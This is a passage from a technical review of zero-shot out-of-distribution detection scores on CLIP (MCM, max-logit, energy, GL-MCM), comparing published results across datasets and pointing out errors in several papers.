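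Shijo and colleagues found that the best score also changes with the network. They tested classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, without CLIP's text similarities, and measured these FPR95 values:

| Classifier | MSP (%) | Max-logit (%) | Energy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.82 | 80.26 | 86.06 |
| MobileNetV3 | 74.95 | 66.39 | 64.33 |
| Swin Transformer | 54.19 | 47.94 | 48.67 |

Each score ranked first once. Judging by these error rates, high logits for the other classes indicated OOD images on ResNet-50d but ID images on MobileNetV3. The general claim that energy is better than softmax for classifiers trained with cross-entropy is therefore too strong, and the ranking of scores on one of these networks does not reliably predict the ranking on another.

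### The energy result in *Open Horizons*

A more recent energy result on CLIP is easy to misread in the same way. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) treated six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown. They froze CLIP-B/16's image encoder, trained a linear layer on the known classes for 50 epochs and computed energy at τ = 1 from that layer's logits, without using the text encoder.

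On CLIP, energy had the third-highest AUROC of the four scores, at 87.46%. It was behind a score based on the nearest training images (87.95%) and Mahalanobis (87.68%), and ahead of MSP (84.47%). This ranking comes from the paper's table, although its text calls energy second-best. Energy did have the highest AUROC on the two other image encoders, which were trained without text, so the paper has some basis for calling it the most consistent score.

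The false positive rate of 37.58% for energy can't be compared with the FPR95 values above because Bhatti and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, treat OOD as the positive class. Bhatti and colleagues' paper also has a sign error. It defines energy as the logarithm of the summed exponentials, without a minus sign, but says that higher values indicate OOD images. With trained logits, that rule should reverse the ranking and push the AUROC below 50%, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.

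### Maximum similarity after fine-tuning

Training can also improve max-logit while keeping the comparison between images and class names. Ming and Li tested this on Caltech-101, Stanford-Cars, Food-101, Oxford-Pets and ImageNet-1k, using the same setup as in their comparison of MSP and MCM, with both encoders frozen.

They compared CoOp, which learns part of the prompt, with three other ways of adapting CLIP. CoCoOp also uses a small network to adjust the learned part for each image. TipAdaptor needs no training. For each class, it sums the image's similarity to the class prompt and its similarity to the labelled pictures of that class. TipAdaptorF does the same but fine-tunes the stored embeddings of the pictures.

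The effect was largest on Caltech-101. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent.

| Method | Max-logit | Energy | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 37.96 | 58.61 | 15.28 |
| TipAdaptor | 13.86 | 17.70 | 6.19 |
| TipAdaptorF | 14.78 | 17.26 | 6.07 |
| CoOp | 8.35 | 10.46 | 6.41 |
| CoCoOp | 5.94 | 10.65 | 5.02 |

CoCoOp lowered the error rate of max-logit by 32 points and narrowed its gap to MCM from almost 23 points to less than one. Energy improved by even more points, but it started much worse and stayed behind max-logit with every method. All three scores are computed from the same adapted similarities, so the measured benefit of fine-tuning depends heavily on which score a paper reports.

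Ming and Li measured the angle between each image and its closest class prompt to find out why. CoOp and CoCoOp moved ID images closer to their nearest prompt and OOD images further away, by only a few degrees. But at a cosine of 0.25 (about 75.5 degrees), a change of three degrees changes the cosine by about 0.05, a quarter of the range in which CLIP's cosines usually lie.

CoOp's cross-entropy loss is shift-invariant and rewards only a larger lead for the correct class. Training probably still raises the highest cosine of ID images because that cosine includes the lead. If sharpness grows much more for ID images than for OOD images, it can outweigh the differences in the mean, and max-logit then ranks images more like MCM does. This would explain why the two scores converged on Caltech-101, though Ming and Li did not measure the mean and the sharpness separately.

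Max-logit was already strong on the three single-subject lists before any fine-tuning, which left little room for improvement. Its FPR95 was 0.07% on Oxford-Pets, 0.07% on Stanford-Cars and 1.24% on Food-101, lower than MCM's in each case. Fine-tuning with CoOp then reduced the Food-101 figure to 0.36% and raised the Oxford-Pets figure negligibly, to 0.11%.

On ImageNet-1k, MCM still beat max-logit, by 7.44 points of FPR95 according to Ming and Li. MCM's average FPR95 with CoOp was 37.74%. If the margin also refers to CoOp, max-logit's FPR95 was about 45%, compared with the 69% that Ming and colleagues had measured without training. MCM improved by only 5 points from its zero-shot result, so the learned prompts removed most of max-logit's disadvantage.

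With CoOp, the scores ranked in the same order on two additional OOD sets. On OpenImage-O, the FPR95 was 36.68% for MCM, 39.18% for max-logit and 56.89% for MSP. ImageNet-O, whose images were selected to mislead ImageNet classifiers, was much harder, with an FPR95 of 61.50% for MCM, 70.75% for max-logit and 77.20% for MSP.

The gain also depends on the image encoder. Ming and Li repeated the CoOp experiment on Caltech-101 with other versions of CLIP. Max-logit beat MCM with a ResNet-50 encoder, at 12.65% against 14.67%, but did far worse with a ResNet-101, at 26.93% against 8.54%. Their max-logit result for the larger CLIP-L/14 is unreliable because the values for the four OOD sets are identical to those of CLIP-B/32 and average 17.13%, not the 12.30% in the table. Someone probably copied the wrong rows.

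## Adding image patches: global and local matching in GL-MCM

MCM, max-logit and energy all work from a single embedding of the whole image, so they can reject an image that shows a listed object alongside unlisted ones. If "traffic light" is on the user's list, a street photograph with a small traffic light is ID. But the cars, people and buildings around it also shape the embedding, and may leave its match with "traffic light" too weak. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds a second score computed from patches of the image, so that one well-matching patch can make up for a weak overall match.

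### How pooling dilutes a small object

CLIP's image encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each region, and then pools the grid into one embedding. In the ResNet versions of CLIP, an attention layer does the pooling. It computes a vector called the query, q, from the average of the grid, and a key k_i and a value v_i from each region i. Before CLIP rescales it to length 1, the embedding is

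z = Proj(Σ a_i v_i)

where Proj is a linear map into the space that images and texts share. The weights a_i are the softmax of q · k_i / D over the regions, with D a constant, so they add up to 1.

These weights depend only on the image, not on the user's list, so the pooling can't favour regions that show a listed object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regions with the traffic light receive 5% of the weight, and that "traffic light" scores 0.12 above the average class there and average elsewhere. Its lead in the pooled vector is then only 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006. Rescaling the vector to length 1 raises this lead somewhat, but raises every other class's lead in the same proportion.

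### A separate vector for each patch

Because Proj is linear, CLIP could equally well project first and pool afterwards:

z = Σ a_i Proj(v_i)

Each Proj(v_i) is therefore a vector in the same space as the text embeddings. Leaving out the weighted sum gives one vector per region, which a detector can compare with the class prompts. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) introduced this shortcut, called MaskCLIP, in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* to label every part of an image without training. They explain that using the unmodified attention layer with each region's own query failed because CLIP's pretraining had only used the query for the whole image.

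The ViT-B/16 encoder divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Its query comes from a special token instead of the averaged grid, and each layer adds its input back to its output. Zhou and colleagues adapt the shortcut to both differences. But a ViT layer also has a nonlinear step after the attention, so projecting before pooling no longer gives exactly the same result as pooling before projecting. This makes the patch vectors of a ViT less directly related to its image embedding than those of a ResNet. Each patch vector also contains information from other patches, because earlier layers mix information between them.

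CLIP's training compares captions only with whole images, so it isn't obvious that these vectors should match text well. Zhou and colleagues expect them to, because many captions mention several objects and CLIP has to recognise each one to pick the right caption. Researchers who use CLIP to find defects in photographs have been less optimistic. According to the review in *MoECLIP* (2026), two earlier papers found that the encoder's ordinary patch features are poorly aligned with text. *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) calls MaskCLIP's own outputs noisy. The shortcut is still a widely adopted reference method, as *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) notes. Newer models such as SigLIP2 and PE-Core provide patch vectors in other ways, which De la Jara and colleagues do not regard as equivalent.

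### The two patch-based scores

Local maximum concept matching (L-MCM) applies the MCM formula to every patch and keeps the highest value over all patches and classes. If s_{i,c} is the cosine between patch i and the prompt for class c, then

S_L-MCM = max_{i,c} exp(s_{i,c}/τ) / [exp(s_{i,1}/τ) + … + exp(s_{i,K}/τ)]

GL-MCM adds this to the score for the whole image:

S_GL-MCM = S_MCM + w × S_L-MCM

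Miyai and colleagues write λ for the weight w, which has nothing to do with the threshold λ.

The approximation of MCM by sharpness also applies to each patch. At τ = 1, it gives

K × S_GL-MCM ≈ 1 + w + g + w × g_patch

where g is the sharpness of the whole image and g_patch is the sharpness of its sharpest patch. GL-MCM therefore ranks images by a weighted sum of the two. Like MCM, it ignores how high the cosines are, and it does so separately for every patch.

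The next table applies this to four images with invented values.

| Image | g | g_patch | g + 0.5 × g_patch | g + g_patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a dog (ID) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.160 | 0.22 |
| Street with a small traffic light (ID) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.115 | 0.19 |
| Forest (OOD) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.085 | 0.12 |
| Striped fabric (OOD) | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.130 | 0.21 |

MCM ranks the street below both OOD images. L-MCM ranks the street above the forest but the close-up of the dog below the fabric, because each patch of the close-up shows only fur or part of an ear. GL-MCM ranks both ID images above the forest at either weight. It still ranks the fabric above the street, since one patch of stripes looks like a listed class, perhaps a zebra.

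Accidental matches like this are a risk because L-MCM takes the maximum over many patches. If each of 196 patches independently had a 1% chance of a misleadingly sharp match, 86% of OOD images would contain at least one. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but noise in the patch vectors makes such matches more likely.

Long class lists make the problem worse. Zhou and colleagues found that classes absent from an image act as distractors in segmentation, so they drop every class whose confidence stays below 0.5 in all regions. An OOD detector can't simply do the same, because it has to determine whether any listed class is present.

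### Results on ImageNet-1k

Miyai and colleagues tested the scores on CLIP-B/16 with ImageNet-1k as the ID data and the older suite of four sets as the OOD data. They set w to 0.5. The columns for the individual OOD sets give FPR95 in percent.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 30.91 | 37.59 | 44.69 | 57.77 | 42.74 | 90.77 |
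| L-MCM | 49.19 | 73.65 | 79.14 | 92.39 | 73.59 | 73.73 |
| GL-MCM | 17.42 | 30.75 | 37.62 | 55.20 | 35.25 | 91.51 |

L-MCM alone is a poor detector here, but adding half of its score to the MCM score lowered the average FPR95 by 7.5 points and raised AUROC by only 0.7 points. Almost half of the FPR95 improvement came from iNaturalist's plant images. The larger change in FPR95 would be expected if the patches mainly help a minority of ID images with low MCM scores, because those images largely determine FPR95. GL-MCM also performed about as well as the linear-probe energy score that had beaten MCM in 2022, with a slightly lower FPR95 but also a slightly lower AUROC.

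GL-MCM's advantage over MCM depends on the list of classes. In the 2026 audit by De la Jara and colleagues, GL-MCM did better than MCM on ImageNet-1k but far worse on the bird species of CUB-200.

Two simpler ways of combining the whole image with its patches did worse than GL-MCM on ImageNet-1k. Adding the highest patch cosine to the highest whole-image cosine, without a softmax, gave an FPR95 of 53.10%, compared with 69.08% for the whole-image cosine alone. Patches therefore help the raw cosine too, but the softmax still makes a large difference. Taking the higher of MCM and L-MCM gave 51.50%. Under that rule, one patch that matches a class by chance is enough to get an image accepted, whereas GL-MCM's sum also counts the whole image.

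Miyai and colleagues also tried lowering τ from 1 to 0.01, which raised FPR95 from 35.25% to 50.72%. They describe this as a test of the temperature in the patch score. If they left the whole-image score at τ = 1, the result is weak evidence about the best temperature for GL-MCM. MCM scores at τ = 1 are all close to 0.001 on this list, while patch scores at τ = 0.01 can come close to 1, so L-MCM would have far outweighed MCM.

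### Images with listed and unlisted objects

Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, but the dataset was not designed to test how methods handle them. Miyai and colleagues therefore built two ID datasets from MS-COCO and Pascal VOC, which label the objects in everyday scenes. They divided the classes into ID and OOD and chose images that contain exactly one ID class and at least one OOD class. The COCO set has 5,000 images, with 60 ID and 20 OOD classes, and the VOC set has 1,000 images, with 14 ID and 6 OOD classes. "Person" is an OOD class in both, so a picture of a person with a dog is a typical ID image. The OOD images came from iNaturalist, SUN, Textures, part of ImageNet-22K, and whichever of COCO and VOC did not supply the ID images.

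The tests on these datasets used w = 1. In a further test, each COCO image contained several ID classes as well as OOD objects. The table gives average FPR95 in percent, with AUROC in brackets.

| ID images | MCM | L-MCM | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, one listed class per image | 73.96 (85.55) | 65.30 (83.74) | 62.21 (87.94) |
| COCO, several listed classes | 62.30 (85.62) | 47.31 (86.79) | 45.02 (89.81) |
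| VOC, one listed class per image | 38.88 (92.86) | 48.72 (88.08) | 31.12 (93.81) |

GL-MCM had the best average in all three tests. On COCO, even the patch score alone had a lower error rate than MCM. It did worse on VOC, so the patch score is not always better when images mix listed and unlisted objects. The objects in the VOC images may be larger, but Miyai and colleagues did not measure their size.

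These tests favour GL-MCM because every ID image has the problem it was built to solve. Even so, GL-MCM accepted 62% of the OOD images in the main COCO test.

However, some of those errors may be correct detections. VOC has no label for traffic lights, which are one of the ID classes in the COCO test. A VOC street scene that counts as OOD could easily contain one, and the test would count detecting it as an error.

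At thresholds where the two detectors accepted about the same number of OOD images, MCM accepted 3,247 of the 5,000 COCO images and GL-MCM accepted 3,817. Traffic lights accounted for 133 of the additional 570 images, more than any other class, followed by cats, dogs and bottles. People often photograph these things along with other objects.

The patches add some computation. On COCO, GL-MCM took 31.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 19.4 for MCM, and needed hardly any more memory. Grounding DINO, a dedicated object detector, took 87.4 milliseconds and had a slightly lower AUROC, at 87.21%. It also takes all the class names as one text input of at most 256 tokens, so it can't handle the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at once.

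### Textures and the choice of image encoder

The improvement was smallest on Textures. With ImageNet-1k as ID data, GL-MCM improved FPR95 from 57.77% to 55.20%, but AUROC worsened from 86.11% to 85.54%. With COCO as ID data, GL-MCM did worse than MCM, accepting 72.08% of the Textures images where MCM accepted 65.10%.

Miyai and colleagues do not explain this, but they report that the pattern changes with the encoder. With CLIP's ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, GL-MCM lowered the FPR95 on Textures from 60.00% to 46.12%. On iNaturalist, where the ViT had gained most, the error rate stayed almost the same, at 32.12% against 31.98% for MCM. (The paper's text states the iNaturalist result the wrong way round for both encoders.)

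The COCO test with several listed classes suggests that the problem lies in the patch vectors themselves. On Textures, using patches alone gave an FPR95 of 35.74% with the ResNet-50, better than MCM's 47.68%, but 70.24% with the ViT, much worse than MCM's 54.54%. An accidental likeness between stripes and zebras can't explain this difference, since both encoders were tested on the same images. The inexact swap of projection and pooling in the ViT may contribute, but nobody appears to have tested this.

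GL-MCM's benefit also depends on the ID classes. *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching for Few Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* splits ImageNet-1k into its first 500 classes, which are mostly natural, and its last 500, which are mostly man-made objects. On the man-made half, GL-MCM lowered the average FPR95 from 49.18% to 40.85%. On the natural half, it lowered the average only from 14.70% to 13.84%, and raised the error rate on Textures from 20.46% to 27.91%. People tend to photograph tools and furniture alongside other objects, so the man-made half probably has more ID images that would be mistaken for OOD without patch matching.

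### Choosing the weight

Miyai and colleagues chose w by the type of dataset, using 0.5 for ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the picture, and 1 for COCO and VOC, where often no single object does. A user could follow this rule by looking at a few of their own images, without labels or OOD examples. The detector would still be zero-shot in the usual sense, because nothing is trained on the task.

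The particular values are harder to defend as zero-shot, because Miyai and colleagues support them with plots of detection performance at different weights, which require OOD test images. A user who adopts 0.5 or 1 benefits from that comparison only if their own OOD images behave similarly to those test images.

For ImageNet, at least, the search made little difference to the average. In *LoCoOp*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran the same test with w = 1 and measured an average FPR95 of 35.47%, 0.2 points higher than at w = 0.5, and an AUROC 0.7 points lower. The differences were larger on individual OOD sets. The larger weight lowered FPR95 on iNaturalist from 17.42% to 15.18% but raised it on Textures from 55.20% to 57.93%. The best weight therefore depends on the OOD images, which a zero-shot user doesn't know in advance.

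### Whether a mixed image should count as ID

GL-MCM is an improvement only if the user wants to accept images that also contain unlisted objects. Miyai and colleagues cite ImageNet's "stretcher" class, where most pictures also show people, so rejecting all those pictures would make the class useless. Someone who searches a photo collection for cats will likewise want photos that show a cat with a person.

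A camera on a production line, by contrast, may have to raise an alarm whenever something unfamiliar appears, even if a familiar part is visible beside it. GL-MCM would make such a system worse, because the familiar part raises the score. Lowering w makes the score depend more on the whole image, but MCM doesn't specifically check for unlisted objects either. It may still accept a picture in which a listed object is large and the unfamiliar one is small.

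Accepting a mixed image also does not determine its label. GL-MCM takes the two maxima separately, so the whole image may match "truck" best while the highest-scoring patch matches "traffic light". If the detector then assigns the label with the highest whole-image cosine, it accepts the image because of the traffic light but labels it a truck. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not aim to improve classification.

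### Learning prompts with the help of patches

LoCoOp uses the same patch vectors during training. It builds on CoOp, which pulls the text embedding of a class towards whole images, so the embedding may also pick up their backgrounds. To counter this, LoCoOp looks for patches that have little to do with the labelled class. With ImageNet-1k, these are the patches for which the correct class is not among the 200 best matches. LoCoOp adds a loss term that flattens the softmax over the classes on these patches, which pushes the class prompts away from the background. Training takes about 1.4 times as long as with CoOp.

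The GL-MCM paper later tested both methods with and without patches, using 16 labelled images per class and w = 0.5. The table gives average FPR95 in percent on ImageNet-1k.

| Prompts | MCM | GL-MCM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 42.74 | 35.25 | 7.49 |
| CoOp | 36.83 | 30.03 | 6.80 |
| LoCoOp | 33.98 | 28.68 | 5.30 |

LoCoOp with GL-MCM had the lowest error rate. Miyai and colleagues call the two methods highly compatible because LoCoOp already trains on patches. But GL-MCM reduced the error rate less with LoCoOp than with CoOp or the fixed prompts. The two methods may therefore partly correct the same errors, though combining them still seems to help enough to be worthwhile.

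### More patches and better prompts

Later work has questioned both the use of a single patch and the prompts that GL-MCM compares it with. An appendix to the GL-MCM paper had already tested an alternative to the single best patch, which assigns each patch to its best class, averages the scores within each class and uses the highest average. Combined with MCM, this alternative had a better FPR95 than GL-MCM on ImageNet-1k (33.62% against 35.25%) but a much worse one on VOC (37.94% against 31.12%).

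Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea from an earlier method called Local-Prompt, which averages the k highest patch scores. With k = 50 and no training, it had an FPR95 of 33.57% on ImageNet-1k, compared with 35.47% for GL-MCM at w = 1, but the error rate on Textures rose slightly to 58.40%. They did not run it on COCO or VOC. A traffic light that covers four patches can supply only four high scores for its class, so averaging over 50 may well dilute the object's contribution, much as CLIP's pooling does.

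Their main objection is that a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" describes a whole picture and is a poor fit for a patch showing an ear or a paw. They therefore learn separate prompts for patches. For each labelled training image, the 50 patches closest to the correct class are positive examples. The next 50 are negative examples, from which the method learns 300 negative prompts. These patches are harder negative examples than plain background because they still partly resemble the class.

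The prompts learned from 16 labelled images per class lowered the FPR95 of the 50-patch average from 33.57% to 26.8%, with no negative prompts in the score. This supports the objection, but not conclusively, since the labelled images might also have improved the prompts in other ways. With GL-MCM's single patch, the same prompts reached only 32.9%. They were trained on groups of 50 patches, so they may be better suited to a score that uses 50.

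Chen and colleagues also add a score that, for each class, applies the softmax over the 196 patches instead of over the K classes. At τ = 1, this measures how much better the class matches its best patches than the rest of the image. The score therefore rises for a small object in one corner, but not for a class that matches the entire picture equally well. Adding it lowered FPR95 from 26.8% to 22.0%, and including the negative prompts lowered it to 21.4%. LoCoOp, scored with GL-MCM at w = 1, had reached 28.66% with the same number of labelled images.

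Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, gave the GL-MCM paper and code to an AI system that proposes an improvement, programs it and writes a new paper about it. The system revises its method until the results beat the original, for up to 50 rounds. If it measures those results on the usual OOD test sets, the search itself can produce an apparent gain, just as tuning w on them can.

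## How the scores rank on different datasets and label sets

GL-MCM's advantage over MCM on ImageNet-1k is a poor guide to how it would perform on bird species or satellite images. De la Jara and colleagues tested the scores on a much wider range of label sets, using the same code and the same kind of prompt. On CLIP-B/16, the ranking of MCM, max-logit, energy and GL-MCM often changed between label sets.

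### The design of the 2026 audit

The audit's largest experiment used every available test image from 18 ID datasets. Six of them belong to DomainNet, which shows the same everyday classes in photographs, clip art, paintings, sketches, quick drawings and infographics. De la Jara and colleagues averaged these six into one result, so each score has 13 results. The audit compared MSP with MCM on the same 13 lists. Another table in the preprint uses smaller samples of images, and its figures differ by several points on some lists.

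The prompt for every class was "a photo of a" followed by the class name, even when the images were drawings or satellite tiles. The researchers computed the energy score from plain cosine similarities with τ = 1.

The OOD images depended on the label list. ImageNet-1k used the five sets of OpenOOD v1.5, and the CIFAR and MNIST lists used the sets that OpenOOD assigns to them. For CIFAR-100, these are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet as near sets, and handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes and textures as far sets. All the other lists shared one pool of images from SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. The researchers calculated FPR95 for each OOD set and averaged the results, giving small sets the same weight as large ones.

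### Results on CLIP-B/16

The table gives FPR95 in percent for four of the lists and the mean over all 13 results.

| ID dataset | MCM | Max-logit | Energy (τ = 1) | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 60.7 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 53.4 |
| CUB-200 | 26.1 | 3.0 | 19.8 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.8 | 61.6 | 76.7 | 68.1 |
| EuroSAT | 99.6 | 57.2 | 16.8 | 93.1 |
| Mean of 13 | 48.2 | 41.3 | 63.3 | 44.8 |

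The scores rank in a different order on each of the four lists. Over all 13 results, max-logit had the lowest error rate of these scores seven times, GL-MCM four times, energy twice and MCM never. MCM beat max-logit on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-200, Caltech-101 and Pascal VOC, but GL-MCM beat both on each of these.

Max-logit has the lowest mean error rate, but this depends on the choice of datasets. Without CUB-200, GL-MCM would average 44.4% and max-logit 44.5%. The preprint's headline average covers only ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST and weights each family equally. On that average, GL-MCM has 38.1% and max-logit 40.2%. Each of the four scores also has an error rate above 80% on at least one list, which the mean doesn't show.

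Random variation in the test images explains few of the reversals. For 33 of 39 combinations of dataset and model, De la Jara and colleagues estimate a probability above 95% that the leading score is the true winner. But some wins on CLIP-B/16 are very narrow. Max-logit led GL-MCM on DTD with 64.5% against 64.8%, and on Food-101 with 5.2% against 5.6%.

### Why the order changes

At τ = 1, energy ranks images by their mean cosine, MCM ranks them by their sharpness, and max-logit ranks them by the sum of the two. The AUROCs of energy and MCM therefore show how useful the mean cosine and sharpness, respectively, are on a given label list.

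| ID dataset | Energy: mean cosine (%) | MCM: sharpness (%) | Max-logit: sum of both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 41.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| CUB-200 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.4 | 76.3 | 85.7 |
| EuroSAT | 95.9 | 20.2 | 69.3 |

The other lists fit the same pattern. Max-logit had a higher AUROC than MCM on all eight lists where the mean cosine's AUROC was at least 64%, and a lower one on all five where it was 54% or less. A user can't measure the mean cosine's AUROC without OOD images, but can often guess from the class list whether the mean is informative. It usually is when all the classes belong to one subject, and usually isn't when they are varied objects.

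**ImageNet-1k.** The mean cosine points slightly the wrong way on this list, so subtracting it helps. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the average logits of ID and OOD images on CLIP-B/16. Divided by 100, they give these cosines:

| Images | Highest cosine | Mean of the other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
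| ImageNet-1k (ID) | 0.308 | 0.173 | 0.135 |
| iNaturalist | 0.265 | 0.179 | 0.086 |
| SUN | 0.267 | 0.179 | 0.088 |
| Textures | 0.287 | 0.189 | 0.098 |

Texture images match their best class almost as strongly as ID images do, with a gap of 0.021. But they also match the other 999 classes more strongly than ID images do, and subtracting this match from the best-class match widens the gap to 0.037.

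On iNaturalist, the subtraction widens the gap only from 0.043 to 0.049. Yet in tests by Liang and colleagues, max-logit accepted 56.3% of the iNaturalist images and MCM only 31.5%. The small change in the averages probably can't explain that difference. MCM also removes differences in mean cosine between individual images, which the averages don't show, and this may well matter more.

On CUB-200, as in the example of the bird and the car, MCM discards the difference in mean cosine that separates birds from other subjects, while max-logit keeps it. GL-MCM discards it both for the whole image and for each patch.

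This explains why GL-MCM does badly on birds, but not why it does so much worse than MCM (49.1% against 26.1%). A likely reason is that a patch showing part of a wing or a beak fits many species about equally well, so its sharpness is low. An OOD image has 196 patches, and one of them may match a single name by accident. For example, the list includes the barn swallow and the house wren, so a patch showing a barn or a house might match one of those names.

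GL-MCM also did worse than MCM on cat and dog breeds, with an FPR95 of 10.8% against 7.5%. It did better on dishes, where FPR95 fell from 8.6% to 5.6%, and on textures, where it fell from 83.4% to 64.8%. A texture usually fills the picture and a dish fills much of it, so individual patches may show what distinguishes one class from another.

**EuroSAT.** MCM's AUROC on satellite images is 20.2%, which is far below chance, though the preprint describes it as close to chance. In about four out of five random pairs, the OOD image scores higher than the satellite tile. The class names include "forest" and "river", and CLIP learned from captions that mostly describe ordinary photographs, so a picture of a riverbank taken from the ground may match "river" much more distinctly than a tile seen from above. With these class names, MCM classified essentially all the iNaturalist images as in-distribution.

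The mean cosine works well here because a satellite tile matches all the land-use prompts moderately, whereas a photograph of an object or animal matches most of them weakly. Max-logit adds the misleading sharpness to the useful mean, so it falls between the two. Reversing the sign of MCM would raise its AUROC to 79.8%, but a user without OOD images could not know to do this.

On CIFAR-100, neither part is strong alone, but their sum is considerably better than either. The labels "near" and "far" also don't predict difficulty well here. MCM accepted 97.8% of the scenes from Places, a far set, and 88.7% of the images from CIFAR-10, a near set.

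The class names alone don't determine the ranking. On CIFAR-10, max-logit beat MCM by 14.5% to 19.3%. Ming and colleagues found the opposite order on ImageNet-10, which has similar classes but sharper photographs. The OOD sets also differed, so either the image quality or the OOD images could have reversed the order.

All four scores failed on DomainNet, with an average FPR95 ranging from 84.6% for energy to 90.3% for MCM. Energy's lower FPR95 means very little, because its AUROC of 38.9% is below chance. The results for each style are more informative, since the class names stay the same and only the style of the ID images changes. MCM's average FPR95 was 70.3% for photographs, between 92% and 94% for clip art, paintings, sketches and infographics, and 98.7% for quick drawings. The OOD images were mostly photographs, so to do well on the drawings, a detector has to accept a crude sketch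 of a listed object and reject a clear photograph of an unlisted one, even though every prompt begins with "a photo of a".

### MCM on near and far OOD images

MCM's two well-known FPR95 results on ImageNet-1k are about 43% on the older suite and about 61% on OpenOOD v1.5. Both used CLIP-B/16 with similar prompts, and the results on each OOD set show where the difference comes from.

| OOD set | Older suite, Ming and colleagues (%) | OpenOOD v1.5, De la Jara and colleagues (%) |
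|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.9 | 31.9 |
| SUN | 37.6 | – |
| Places | 44.7 | – |
| Textures | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| OpenImage-O | – | 43.7 |
| NINCO | – | 79.9 |
| SSB-hard | – | 88.7 |
| Average | 42.7 | 60.7 |

The two studies' results differ by at most two points on the datasets they share. The far datasets in OpenOOD v1.5 average 45.0%, close to the older suite's 42.7%. Nearly all of the increase from the older suite to OpenOOD v1.5 comes from the two near datasets, NINCO and SSB-hard, which average 84.3%.

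With the same threshold, the detector accepts less than a third of the iNaturalist images but almost nine-tenths of those in SSB-hard. A single average therefore depends heavily on the mix of OOD sets, and even on the order of averaging. Averaging the near and far averages would give 64.7% instead of 60.7%. A new score with an FPR95 of 50% on OpenOOD v1.5 would clearly improve on MCM, but would look worse if compared with the 42.7% from the older suite.

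The near sets also explain most of the disagreement over CUB-200, where MCM averaged 7.1% in Ming and colleagues' study and 26.1% in De la Jara and colleagues' audit. The two studies measured similar values on iNaturalist, 9.8% and 10.5%. The audit's average is higher because of NINCO, at 29.9%, and SSB-hard, at 47.2%.

The large difference between near and far sets also appears with a CLIP model much larger than CLIP-B/16. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports that MCM on that model accepted 16.2% of the images in iNaturalist, a far set, and 49.0% of those in NINCO, a near set.

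### Max-logit and MCM on near OOD images

The audit's near and far averages over all 13 results show a striking difference between the scores:

| Score | Near OOD, FPR95 (%) | Far OOD, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 58.4 | 39.4 |
| Max-logit | 43.2 | 39.9 |
| GL-MCM | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Energy (τ = 1) | 58.7 | 67.4 |

MCM and max-logit are almost equal on the far sets, so max-logit's better overall mean comes almost entirely from the near sets. This does not show that max-logit is generally 15 points better at recognising closely related classes. The audit counts SSB-hard and NINCO as near OOD because of their relation to ImageNet, even when the label list contains satellite or food classes. Most of their images are not close in meaning to those classes.

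Liang and colleagues ran a more direct test with ImageNet-1k as the only ID list. Their far sets were iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and their harder sets were NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. People checked the images by hand to remove anything belonging to ImageNet-1k.

| Score | Far FPR95 (%) | Far AUROC (%) | Harder FPR95 (%) | Harder AUROC (%) |
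|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.7 | 90.7 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Max-logit | 64.9 | 83.8 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| Energy | 77.4 | 79.7 | 81.6 | 74.8 |

MCM's 21-point advantage over max-logit on the far sets disappears on the harder ones. On ImageNet-OOD alone, max-logit had a lower error rate than MCM (75.9% against 81.0%), although their AUROCs differed by less than half a point. GL-MCM averaged an FPR95 of 75.3% on the harder sets, 3.5 points lower than MCM's.

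One possible reason is that the far sets contain types of images, such as close-ups of surfaces, that match the whole list unusually well. Subtracting the mean corrects for that. Images from ImageNet-21K, ImageNet's parent collection, look much like the ID images, so their mean cosines are probably similar and there is less to correct. This would also help explain why Galil and colleagues, who also took their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, found the raw cosine better than the softmax on CLIP.

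The two studies don't agree completely about max-logit. Liang and colleagues measured error rates on four of the five OOD sets that the audit used for ImageNet-1k. Even if max-logit had accepted every image in the fifth, SSB-hard, their average would be only 74.8%. The audit's average was 75.7%, so max-logit must have done worse in the audit on at least some of the shared sets. The studies' MCM results on these sets agree closely, apart from a three-point difference on OpenImage-O. Max-logit may be more sensitive to the wording of the prompts, and its tie with MCM on the harder sets might not hold with different prompts.

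The energy results differ much more. Liang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 79.7% on the far sets, compared with 41.2% over all five sets in the audit. The near sets can't explain the gap, because energy still reached 74.8% on Liang and colleagues' harder sets. Their published logits are CLIP's cosines multiplied by 100, so they probably computed energy at this native scale, where it ranks images more like max-logit.

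### The effect of the number of classes

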